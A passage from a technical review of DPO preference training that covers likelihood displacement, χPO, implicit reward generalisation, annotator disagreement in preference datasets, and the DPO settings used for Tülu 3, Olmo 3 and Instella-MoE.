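A common remedy for displacement adds $-\gamma \log \pi(y_w \mid x)$ to the loss, so that training also imitates the chosen answer. Unlike the DPO gradient, the gradient of this term does not fade as the margin grows. With $\gamma = 1$, training in the three-word example would stop with "No" at 0.85 and "Yes" at 0.07. The margin would be only about 0.015, so the policy would also have learned little about "Never".

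The likelihood term prevented the fall in refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment, but filtering the data worked better. When they kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised the refusal rate more than it did with the likelihood term. Keeping up to 15 per cent gave similar results, but when they kept more than that, the refusal rate fell again.

Yan and colleagues instead weaken the push against rejected answers by using separate coefficients for chosen and rejected answers. With coefficients of 0.1 for chosen answers and 0.08 for rejected ones, scores on the maths tests were up to one point higher than DPO's. On poems, lowering the coefficient for rejected answers below 0.08 made the results worse. Yan and colleagues suggest that training then becomes too much like imitation and generalises less well.

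Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak. Their method, χPO, adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which rises much faster when the policy makes an answer many times more likely than the reference does. In the DPO loss, this means replacing $\log z$ with $z + \log z$, where $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If true rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can multiply an answer's probability by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$, compared with about $1 + R/\beta$ under χPO. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

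Their example has four answers. The reference model usually gives a safe answer or a worthless one. It rarely gives the other two, one excellent and one bad. By chance, no comparison includes either rare answer, and the fitted reward does not correctly distinguish them. The next table shows the calculation for $\beta = 0.1$.

| Policy | Safe (reward 0.5) | Excellent (1) | Bad (0) | Worthless (0) | Average reward |
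|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| DPO | 0.06 | under 0.001 | 0.94 | under 0.001 | 0.03 |
| χPO | 0.72 | 0.002 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

DPO also makes both answers in the data less likely, so displacement can occur with finite rewards. Raising $\beta$ would considerably increase DPO's average reward here, to at most 0.34. Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's advantage grows as the two rare answers become rarer. They also prove that adding a likelihood term to DPO does not solve the problem in general. Their term averages over answers from the reference policy, and the proof covers non-convex policy classes, which include real language models.

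χPO is guaranteed to need an amount of data that depends on how well the reference model covers the policy it has to match, whereas the amount DPO needs depends on the worst-covered policy that training could produce. The guarantee assumes that true rewards are bounded and that pairs are sampled from the reference model. Unanimous labels imply infinite rewards, and χPO's reward formula alone would not make them finite, because $\log z$ still goes to minus infinity as the probability of the rejected answer approaches zero.

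### Early stopping and on-policy pairs

In the summarisation experiment, stopping training after a quarter of the data would have ended the widest-ranging runs when they performed best. Developers would have to judge generated text to find that point, because neither the loss nor the implicit accuracy indicates it. Early stopping also does little to prevent displacement between similar answers, which can begin at very small margins.

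On-policy pairs gave Yan and colleagues their best results, but Razin and colleagues used them in the experiment that halved Llama 3's refusals. The results probably differ because the two groups selected their pairs differently. Yan and colleagues took the best and worst of eight solutions to each problem and discarded problems on which all eight were equally good or bad. Razin and colleagues used two replies to each prompt, and the two usually did the same thing. When they switched to human-labelled replies written by a range of other models, DPO caused neither displacement nor a fall in refusals.

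Off-policy data in the pairs did not always weaken DPO in Yan and colleagues' experiments, although they conclude that any such data does. On SuperCLUE-Math, the 33-billion-parameter model lost 7.3 and 4.7 points in the two settings where one solution in each pair was off-policy, and gained 0.7 when both were. One possible reason is that mixed pairs let a policy reduce the loss by recognising where a solution came from. The 13-billion-parameter model does not fit this explanation, since it did worst when both solutions were off-policy.

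On-policy pairs may slow margin growth for the same reason that they can cause displacement. Two answers from one model share much of their wording and structure, so the updates that raise the probability of one and lower the probability of the other largely cancel. The margin then grows slowly, and what remains of the update can make both answers less likely.

### Implicit and explicit rewards on unfamiliar text

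An explicit reward model may be more accurate on new text than DPO's implicit reward, even when both are trained on the same pairs. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that the two fit the training data about equally well. On five kinds of unfamiliar data, the implicit reward was less accurate at picking the preferred answer, by 3 per cent on average and 7 per cent at most.

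Later work shows that the result depends on what is unfamiliar. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward on the same data, starting from the same six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average accuracy of each kind of reward in per cent.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
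| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same kind | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same answers, reworded or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Same kind | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Maths answers from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Explicit rewards generalise better to new wording, while implicit rewards do as well or better on a new subject. Razin and colleagues' explanation is that an explicit model scores the hidden state of the whole answer, which reflects its meaning, so a paraphrase gets a similar score. The implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of particular tokens, and raising these may lower the log-probabilities of a paraphrase's tokens.

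In a smaller test, the researchers trained models to prefer replies that agreed with a statement, using four hand-written replies on each side. Both the explicit and implicit rewards were always right on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still always right, but the implicit reward was right only about 2 per cent of the time, far worse than guessing. Training had therefore taught it to favour disagreement when the wording changed. This closely resembles the example with "No", "Never" and "Yes".

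They also tested the idea that implicit rewards are weaker because the same model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The models had to recognise a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. On new networks, the implicit reward was right 99.3 per cent of the time and the explicit reward 98.0 per cent, although the implicit reward's language model could not produce a single correct route.

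These accuracies measure how well a model ranks given answers. They support using an explicit reward model to label new pairs between rounds of DPO, as Lin and colleagues recommend. They are weaker evidence that a policy trained by RLHF will write better answers, because the summarisation study found no relationship between implicit accuracy and win rate among models of the same size. Yan and colleagues compared the policies themselves on writing poems and slogans. PPO beat DPO on six of seven measures, and DPO won on the number of lines.

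### How much is due to unanimity

The experiment closest to the proof's assumptions is a simulation by Yan and colleagues with four prompts, ten possible answers and an annotator who never errs. They trained a small network on these labels for 500 epochs. The correct answers became more likely at first, then less likely as probability moved to answers outside the training data. Long training on unanimous labels can therefore make correct answers less likely when answers share parameters. The simulation did not include a comparison with divided labels, which might have prevented the decline.

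Some results seem to have other causes. Razin and colleagues used a single preference label for each pair, so the labels were equally unanimous in all their groups of 512 pairs. Chosen answers still lost probability in the groups where the two answers were similar and gained it where they were distinct. Yan and colleagues also used one label per pair in all four versions of their maths data, but margins and scores differed depending on who wrote the solutions. Summary quality declined before the end of the first epoch under both DPO and a hinge loss, which is also hard to attribute to the pursuit of infinite margins.

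Unanimous labels could still make these problems worse, because they leave no opposing labels to keep the margin finite. None of the experiments isolates this effect, since none varies the number of labels per pair. A direct test would keep the prompts, answers and number of updates fixed, draw either one label or many for each pair from a known preference probability, and compare the margins and output quality over several epochs. The DPO-PRO experiments already used a reward model to assign such probabilities to UltraFeedback.

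## What preference datasets and published training recipes show

DPO training data usually record only a winner and a loser for each pair of answers, even when several people judged them. A few public datasets keep the individual judgements, which show how much disagreement is lost in this format.

### How many people label a pair, and how often they agree

MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, so the difference between an annotator's scores for two answers gives that annotator's preference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that annotators favoured opposite answers in 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs,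 leaving out pairs on which nobody saw more than a slight difference. They also report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) treats a tie as a separate verdict, which makes agreement harder to reach. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1 per cent of MultiPref pairs. On 2,885 pairs, the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other, but the two groups disagreed on 23.6 per cent of these pairs. All four labels therefore matched on about 2,200 pairs, or 21 per cent of the dataset. The two groups named opposite winners on 9.2 per cent of the 2,885 pairs. These 2,885 pairs are probably easier to judge than the rest of the dataset.

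Averaging removes much of this disagreement. Expert and crowd labels ranked the six models in the same order, although Jha estimates a 0.86 probability that a ranking of ten models would change. DPO benefits less from averaging because it trains on the individual labels.

Agreement can be higher on other material. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with each other on almost 80 per cent of 300 pairs, and AI annotators on more than 90 per cent. If human agreement were 80 per cent on every pair, about 89 per cent of people would favour the same answer, and the optimal reward margin would still be finite, at 2.1.

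Many datasets do not allow such a check. Jha points out that PRISM, a large collection of conversations with language models, has only one participant for each conversation. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses only the comparisons with at least two labellers, which were a small part of the dataset.

### How graded judgements become unanimous

Suppose five annotators score two answers separately, as in HelpSteer2.

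| | Annotator 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Answer B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.4 |

If two annotators prefer response A, two prefer B and one sees no difference, a developer who compares mean scores can still mark A as chosen and B as rejected. The dataset then records only that A won, and no finite margin between the two responses' implicit rewards minimises the DPO loss on that record. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead uses the fraction of votes for each response, counting a tie as half a vote for each. A then gets 2.5 votes out of 5, and the optimal margin is 0.

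Majority voting has the same effect. If three of MultiPref's four annotators prefer one answer and the fourth prefers the other, the optimal margin is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ when all four labels are kept, but infinite when only the majority label is kept. Cho and colleagues object that DPO treats every such label as completely reliable.

Developers also lose information before this step. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), HelpSteer2 originally included only mean scores, and an update later added the individual ones. Jha's statement that the dataset has no individual labels therefore applies only to the original release. Zhang and colleagues note that this release also left out pairs with high disagreement. *ResponseRank* (2025) found that 26 per cent of the MultiPref annotations it used were ties. To imitate usual RLHF data collection, it drew one of the four annotations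 for each pair at random and ignored the pair if that annotation was a tie.

The rule for settling split votes can change a large share of the labels. In MultiPref, two experts and two crowdworkers label each pair, so either group can split evenly. Jha compared five ways of handling these splits. Depending on the rule, experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 2.5 to 29.8 per cent of pairs in the full dataset.

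To test the effect of including dissenting labels, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, once on majority labels and once on every individual label. On 500 held-out MultiPref pairs, they measured the probability each model gave to the answer it scored higher. Where annotators largely agreed, the average fell from 0.79 with majority labels to 0.67 with all labels, equivalent to a drop in the reward margin from about 1.3 to 0.7. On HelpSteer2, it fell only from 0.75 to 0.72.

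This is close to the comparison that DPO experiments lack, and it supports the prediction that opposing labels restrain rewards. But both versions scored disputed pairs about as decisively as pairs on which people agreed, so neither had learned to recognise the disputed ones. A network has to infer from the text which questions divide people, and a few labels per pair may not be enough for it to learn this.

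### What labels follow besides quality

Zhang and colleagues read a sample of disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes of each dispute, allowing several per pair. The table lists the most common causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Matters of taste | 14% | 22% |
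| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

These figures show what people disagree about, not the direction of any bias. When annotators differ over length, their labels partly cancel out if the developer keeps them all. Zhang and colleagues add that earlier work found a preference for longer answers overall, so a dataset can have both a shared bias towards length and wide disagreement about it.

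*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, measures answer length in training data. In a fifth of the pairs judged by GPT-4.1, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. In pairs that took the chosen answer from a large model and the rejected one from a small model, the corresponding figure was 564 tokens. The developers found that models trained on such pairs wrote considerably longer answers. The measurement cannot separate bias from quality, since a longer answer may also be better. The developers also found the extra length useful for reasoning tasks.

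AI annotators introduce errors of their own. Jha had three open models, two from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, judge samples of 2,500 MultiPref pairs with the answers in both orders. Swapping the order reversed the verdict on 45, 25 and 24 per cent of pairs. If one of the two conflicting verdicts is always right and developers choose the order at random, these reversals alone would make 12 to 22 per cent of the labels wrong. A random order at least prevents these errors from following a feature of the answers, so they resemble random noise more than errors from a length bias do.

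The output format mattered even more. When one judge had to write a bare digit instead of a structured record, its verdict stayed the same on only 47 per cent of 500 pairs. It switched from answer A to answer B in 146 cases and from B to A in 3. All three judges also agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. AI annotators can share the same biases, so high agreement between them is weak evidence of accuracy.

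None of these audits measured how strongly labels correlate with flattery or a confident tone. Zhang and colleagues' ten causes of disagreement include neither. The planted-bias experiments also mostly tested length, so the evidence about real labels is much better for length than for flattery or tone.

### How many labels look wrong

Most open DPO datasets have no individual judgements, so *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model to check five of them. In UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, ORPO's dataset and Tülu 3's preference data, the reward model scored the chosen answer higher in only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs. It agreed with the labels more often in the fifth dataset, which contains computer code, where mistakes are easier to see.

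If every disagreement between the reward model and the labels were a labelling error, the error rate would be 20 to 30 per cent, within the range that *ROPO* cites. But the reward model can also be wrong, and the responses in many pairs may be close in quality. The reward model was trained on preference data, so any bias it shares with the labels would count as agreement. A second reward model gave similar results, so a fault specific to the first is less likely, but the two could share a fault.

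Djuhera and colleagues also trained two models on each dataset with the same settings. Every dataset raised both models' average scores over 14 benchmarks, from 50.1 to between 50.2 and 54.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 56.6 to between 57.0 and 59.6 for Qwen2.5 7B. DPO therefore improved these models despite doubtful labels. Better data still helped, as a mixture filtered by prompt quality and reward scores was 30 per cent smaller than Tülu 3's dataset but did better on key benchmarks.

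Labels from a weak model can outperform human ones. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained small models of 125 million and 500 million parameters on part of Anthropic's human-labelled data and had them label the rest. Policies trained on the 30 per cent of pairs where the small model was most confident did better than policies trained on all the human labels. The gain may come from discarding close pairs, since the confident pairs are probably those with a clear difference between the answers. The policies also started from different supervised models, because each starting model was trained on the answers its labels favoured. Each result comes from a single run scored by a reward model.

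### The settings of released models

Developers' technical reports describe how they train under these conditions. Llama 3 used DPO in a large project in 2024. *Tulu 3* (2024) documented a post-training recipe that later open models have largely followed. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (September 2026) describes one of these models, built by AMD, which has 16 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token.

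| Model | $\beta$ | Passes over the data | Source of the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 5 | 1 | Answers from many models, ranked by an AI judge |
| Olmo 3 Think | 5 | 1 | Qwen3 32B (chosen) and Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 5 | 1 | The same two models, plus pairs ranked by GPT-4.1 |
| Instella-MoE | 5 | 0.75 | Olmo 3 Think's pairs |

A $\beta$ of 5 looks like a far stronger penalty than the 0.1 of the original paper, but Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 use a different loss. As *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains, the OLMo version divides each answer's implicit reward $\hat r$ by its number of tokens:

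$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\hat r(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\hat r(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right).$$

For two answers of equal length $L$, this is ordinary DPO with a coefficient of $\beta/L$.

| Length of both answers, in tokens | Equivalent $\beta$ in ordinary DPO |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 |
| 250 | 0.02 |
| 500 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 |

For answers of 250 to 500 tokens, the recipe therefore matches the values of 0.01 and 0.02 that worked best for Liu and colleagues. For long reasoning traces, it lets the policy move much further from the reference. To reach a margin of 2.2 on two 200-token answers, the log-probability gap must change by 88 nats, compared with 22 at the original setting.

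A poor reference is therefore easier to override, but biased labels also move the gap four times as far. The loss has no likelihood term to keep the probability of the chosen answer from falling.

Instella-MoE's report gives no formula for its loss, but its $\beta$ of 5 suggests the same normalisation, because in ordinary DPO a change of only 0.44 nats in the gap would give a margin of 2.2.

### The reasons developers give

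Tülu 3's developers compared ordinary DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO, and chose the last because it was the only one that improved on the starting checkpoint overall. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) cited this finding and used length normalisation in all its DPO runs.

Olmo 3's developers also took their method for making preference pairs from that paper. According to the paper, a model trained with DPO learns from the difference in quality between two answers, so the chosen answer need not be good enough to imitate. The developers had found that more supervised training on Qwen3 32B's reasoning made their model worse. DPO improved the model when they used the same reasoning as the chosen answers and much weaker reasoning from Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected ones.

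The developers' tests on a 7-billion-parameter development model support the idea. The average over nine benchmarks was 51.9 before preference training and 55.5 after training on the older OLMo 2 pairs. Pairs made with a newer judge and stronger answer models gave 55.4, so better answers alone brought no gain. The average rose to 56.3 when they made sure weak models supplied some of the answers, and to 57.4 when they also used the worst answer as the rejected one.

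Wider differences in quality make wrong labels less likely, but they also bring back the conditions of the unanimity proof. When an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model is paired with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, nearly everyone would probably agree on which is better, so even many labels per pair would do little to keep the margin finite. Nobody judges the individual answers in these pairs. The larger model's answer is always labelled the winner, so training can lower the loss by reinforcing any difference between the two models' writing, such as length.

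To limit this effect, Olmo 3's developers filtered the chat and multi-turn parts of the Instruct data, keeping only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. Length normalisation was evidently not enough, which makes sense because it changes how the loss counts tokens but not the labels. Filtering lowered scores on mathematics tests, but the developers preferred the shorter answers when they tried the models themselves. The length-controlled 7-billion-parameter model also did better overall after reinforcement learning. They suspect that shorter answers made better use of the limited space available during that stage.

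The developers also limited the amount of training. Scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles levelled off or fell after about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on a mathematics competition kept rising for longer. The developers therefore tuned the number of pairs along with the learning rate. They cite Azar and colleagues in support of early stopping, but the cause of the decline is unclear. The runs used new pairs throughout instead of repeating old ones, and a policy can also get worse by moving too far from its reference long before its margins become extreme.

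Instella-MoE's developers trained even more cautiously, making three quarters of a pass over 150,000 pairs in batches of 256, or about 440 updates. Their peak learning rate was less than a thousandth of the rate for supervised fine-tuning. A policy trained this briefly can stay close to its reference even when the loss could have its optimum far away.

### Where DPO stands in current pipelines

Developers of open models still use DPO, now mostly as a middle stage. Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The Olmo 3 report notes that most of the recent projects on reasoning models had left out preference training, with SmolLM3 as an exception.

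To justify keeping the DPO stage, Olmo 3's developers applied the same 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter model with and without DPO beforehand. Few technical reports include this comparison.

| Training | Average over ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.1 |
| Then DPO | 72.7 |
| Then reinforcement learning, without DPO | 71.9 |
| Then DPO and reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

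The training stages seem to complement each other, although each figure comes from one evaluation run. With DPO, accuracy on one coding benchmark rose from 67.8 to 75.1 per cent, but a score for following precise instructions fell from 77.9 to 75.9 and recovered only with reinforcement learning.

Instella-MoE also uses its DPO model as a teacher. The developers use reinforcement learning to train a specialist in following instructions, then train the final model to imitate the specialist on instruction-following prompts and the DPO model on all other prompts. A bias from DPO could therefore pass into the final model, since no later reward on those other prompts would correct it.

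Much less is public about closed models, whose developers generally do not release their preference pairs. OpenAI offers DPO to customers who want to adapt its models, but this does not show that it trains its own flagship models this way. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used the service to fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini for three passes over 438 pairs, with $\beta$ between 0.05 and 2. By design, the labels favoured the same type of answer in every pair.

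### How far recipes can serve as evidence

Published settings worked for the developers' own model and data but may not suit another project. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik (2026) tested a dense grid of settings on several sizes of one model family. The best learning rate varied with model size, and the settings with the lowest validation loss often did not have the best benchmark scores. Good settings also did not transfer between datasets. The shared $\beta$ of 5 may therefore reflect common software and a common origin in Tülu 3 as much as independent discovery.

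It is hard to tell from a published loss curve how far a policy has moved from its reference model. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows runs with different values of $\beta$ that have nearly the same loss, although their KL divergences from the reference differ several-fold. The losses can match because a larger $\beta$ can offset a smaller movement.

Most additions to a recipe could affect results for several reasons. Length normalisation changes both the treatment of length and the strength of the penalty. Replacing strong rejected answers with weak ones changes the accuracy of the labels, the difference in length and how fast margins grow. Olmo 3's developers wanted a better model and did not need to separate these effects. They chose checkpoints using both benchmark scores and informal trials, which would not reliably expose a bias that the benchmarks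 or the developers shared.

Reports on training recipes seldom describe failed runs, but the Instella-MoE report includes one. In the first attempt, DPO converged normally but left the model less accurate. The model sends each token to a few of its specialised subnetworks, called experts, and a balancing mechanism spreads the work among them. During DPO, this mechanism changed the first-choice expert for 54 per cent of tokens. When the developers switched it off, the first choice changed for 5 per cent of tokens, and DPO improved the quality of the answers while preserving the model's reasoning. The failure had no obvious connection to biased labels, the reference model or unbounded rewards, and the developers did not see it when they applied the same recipe to a model without experts.
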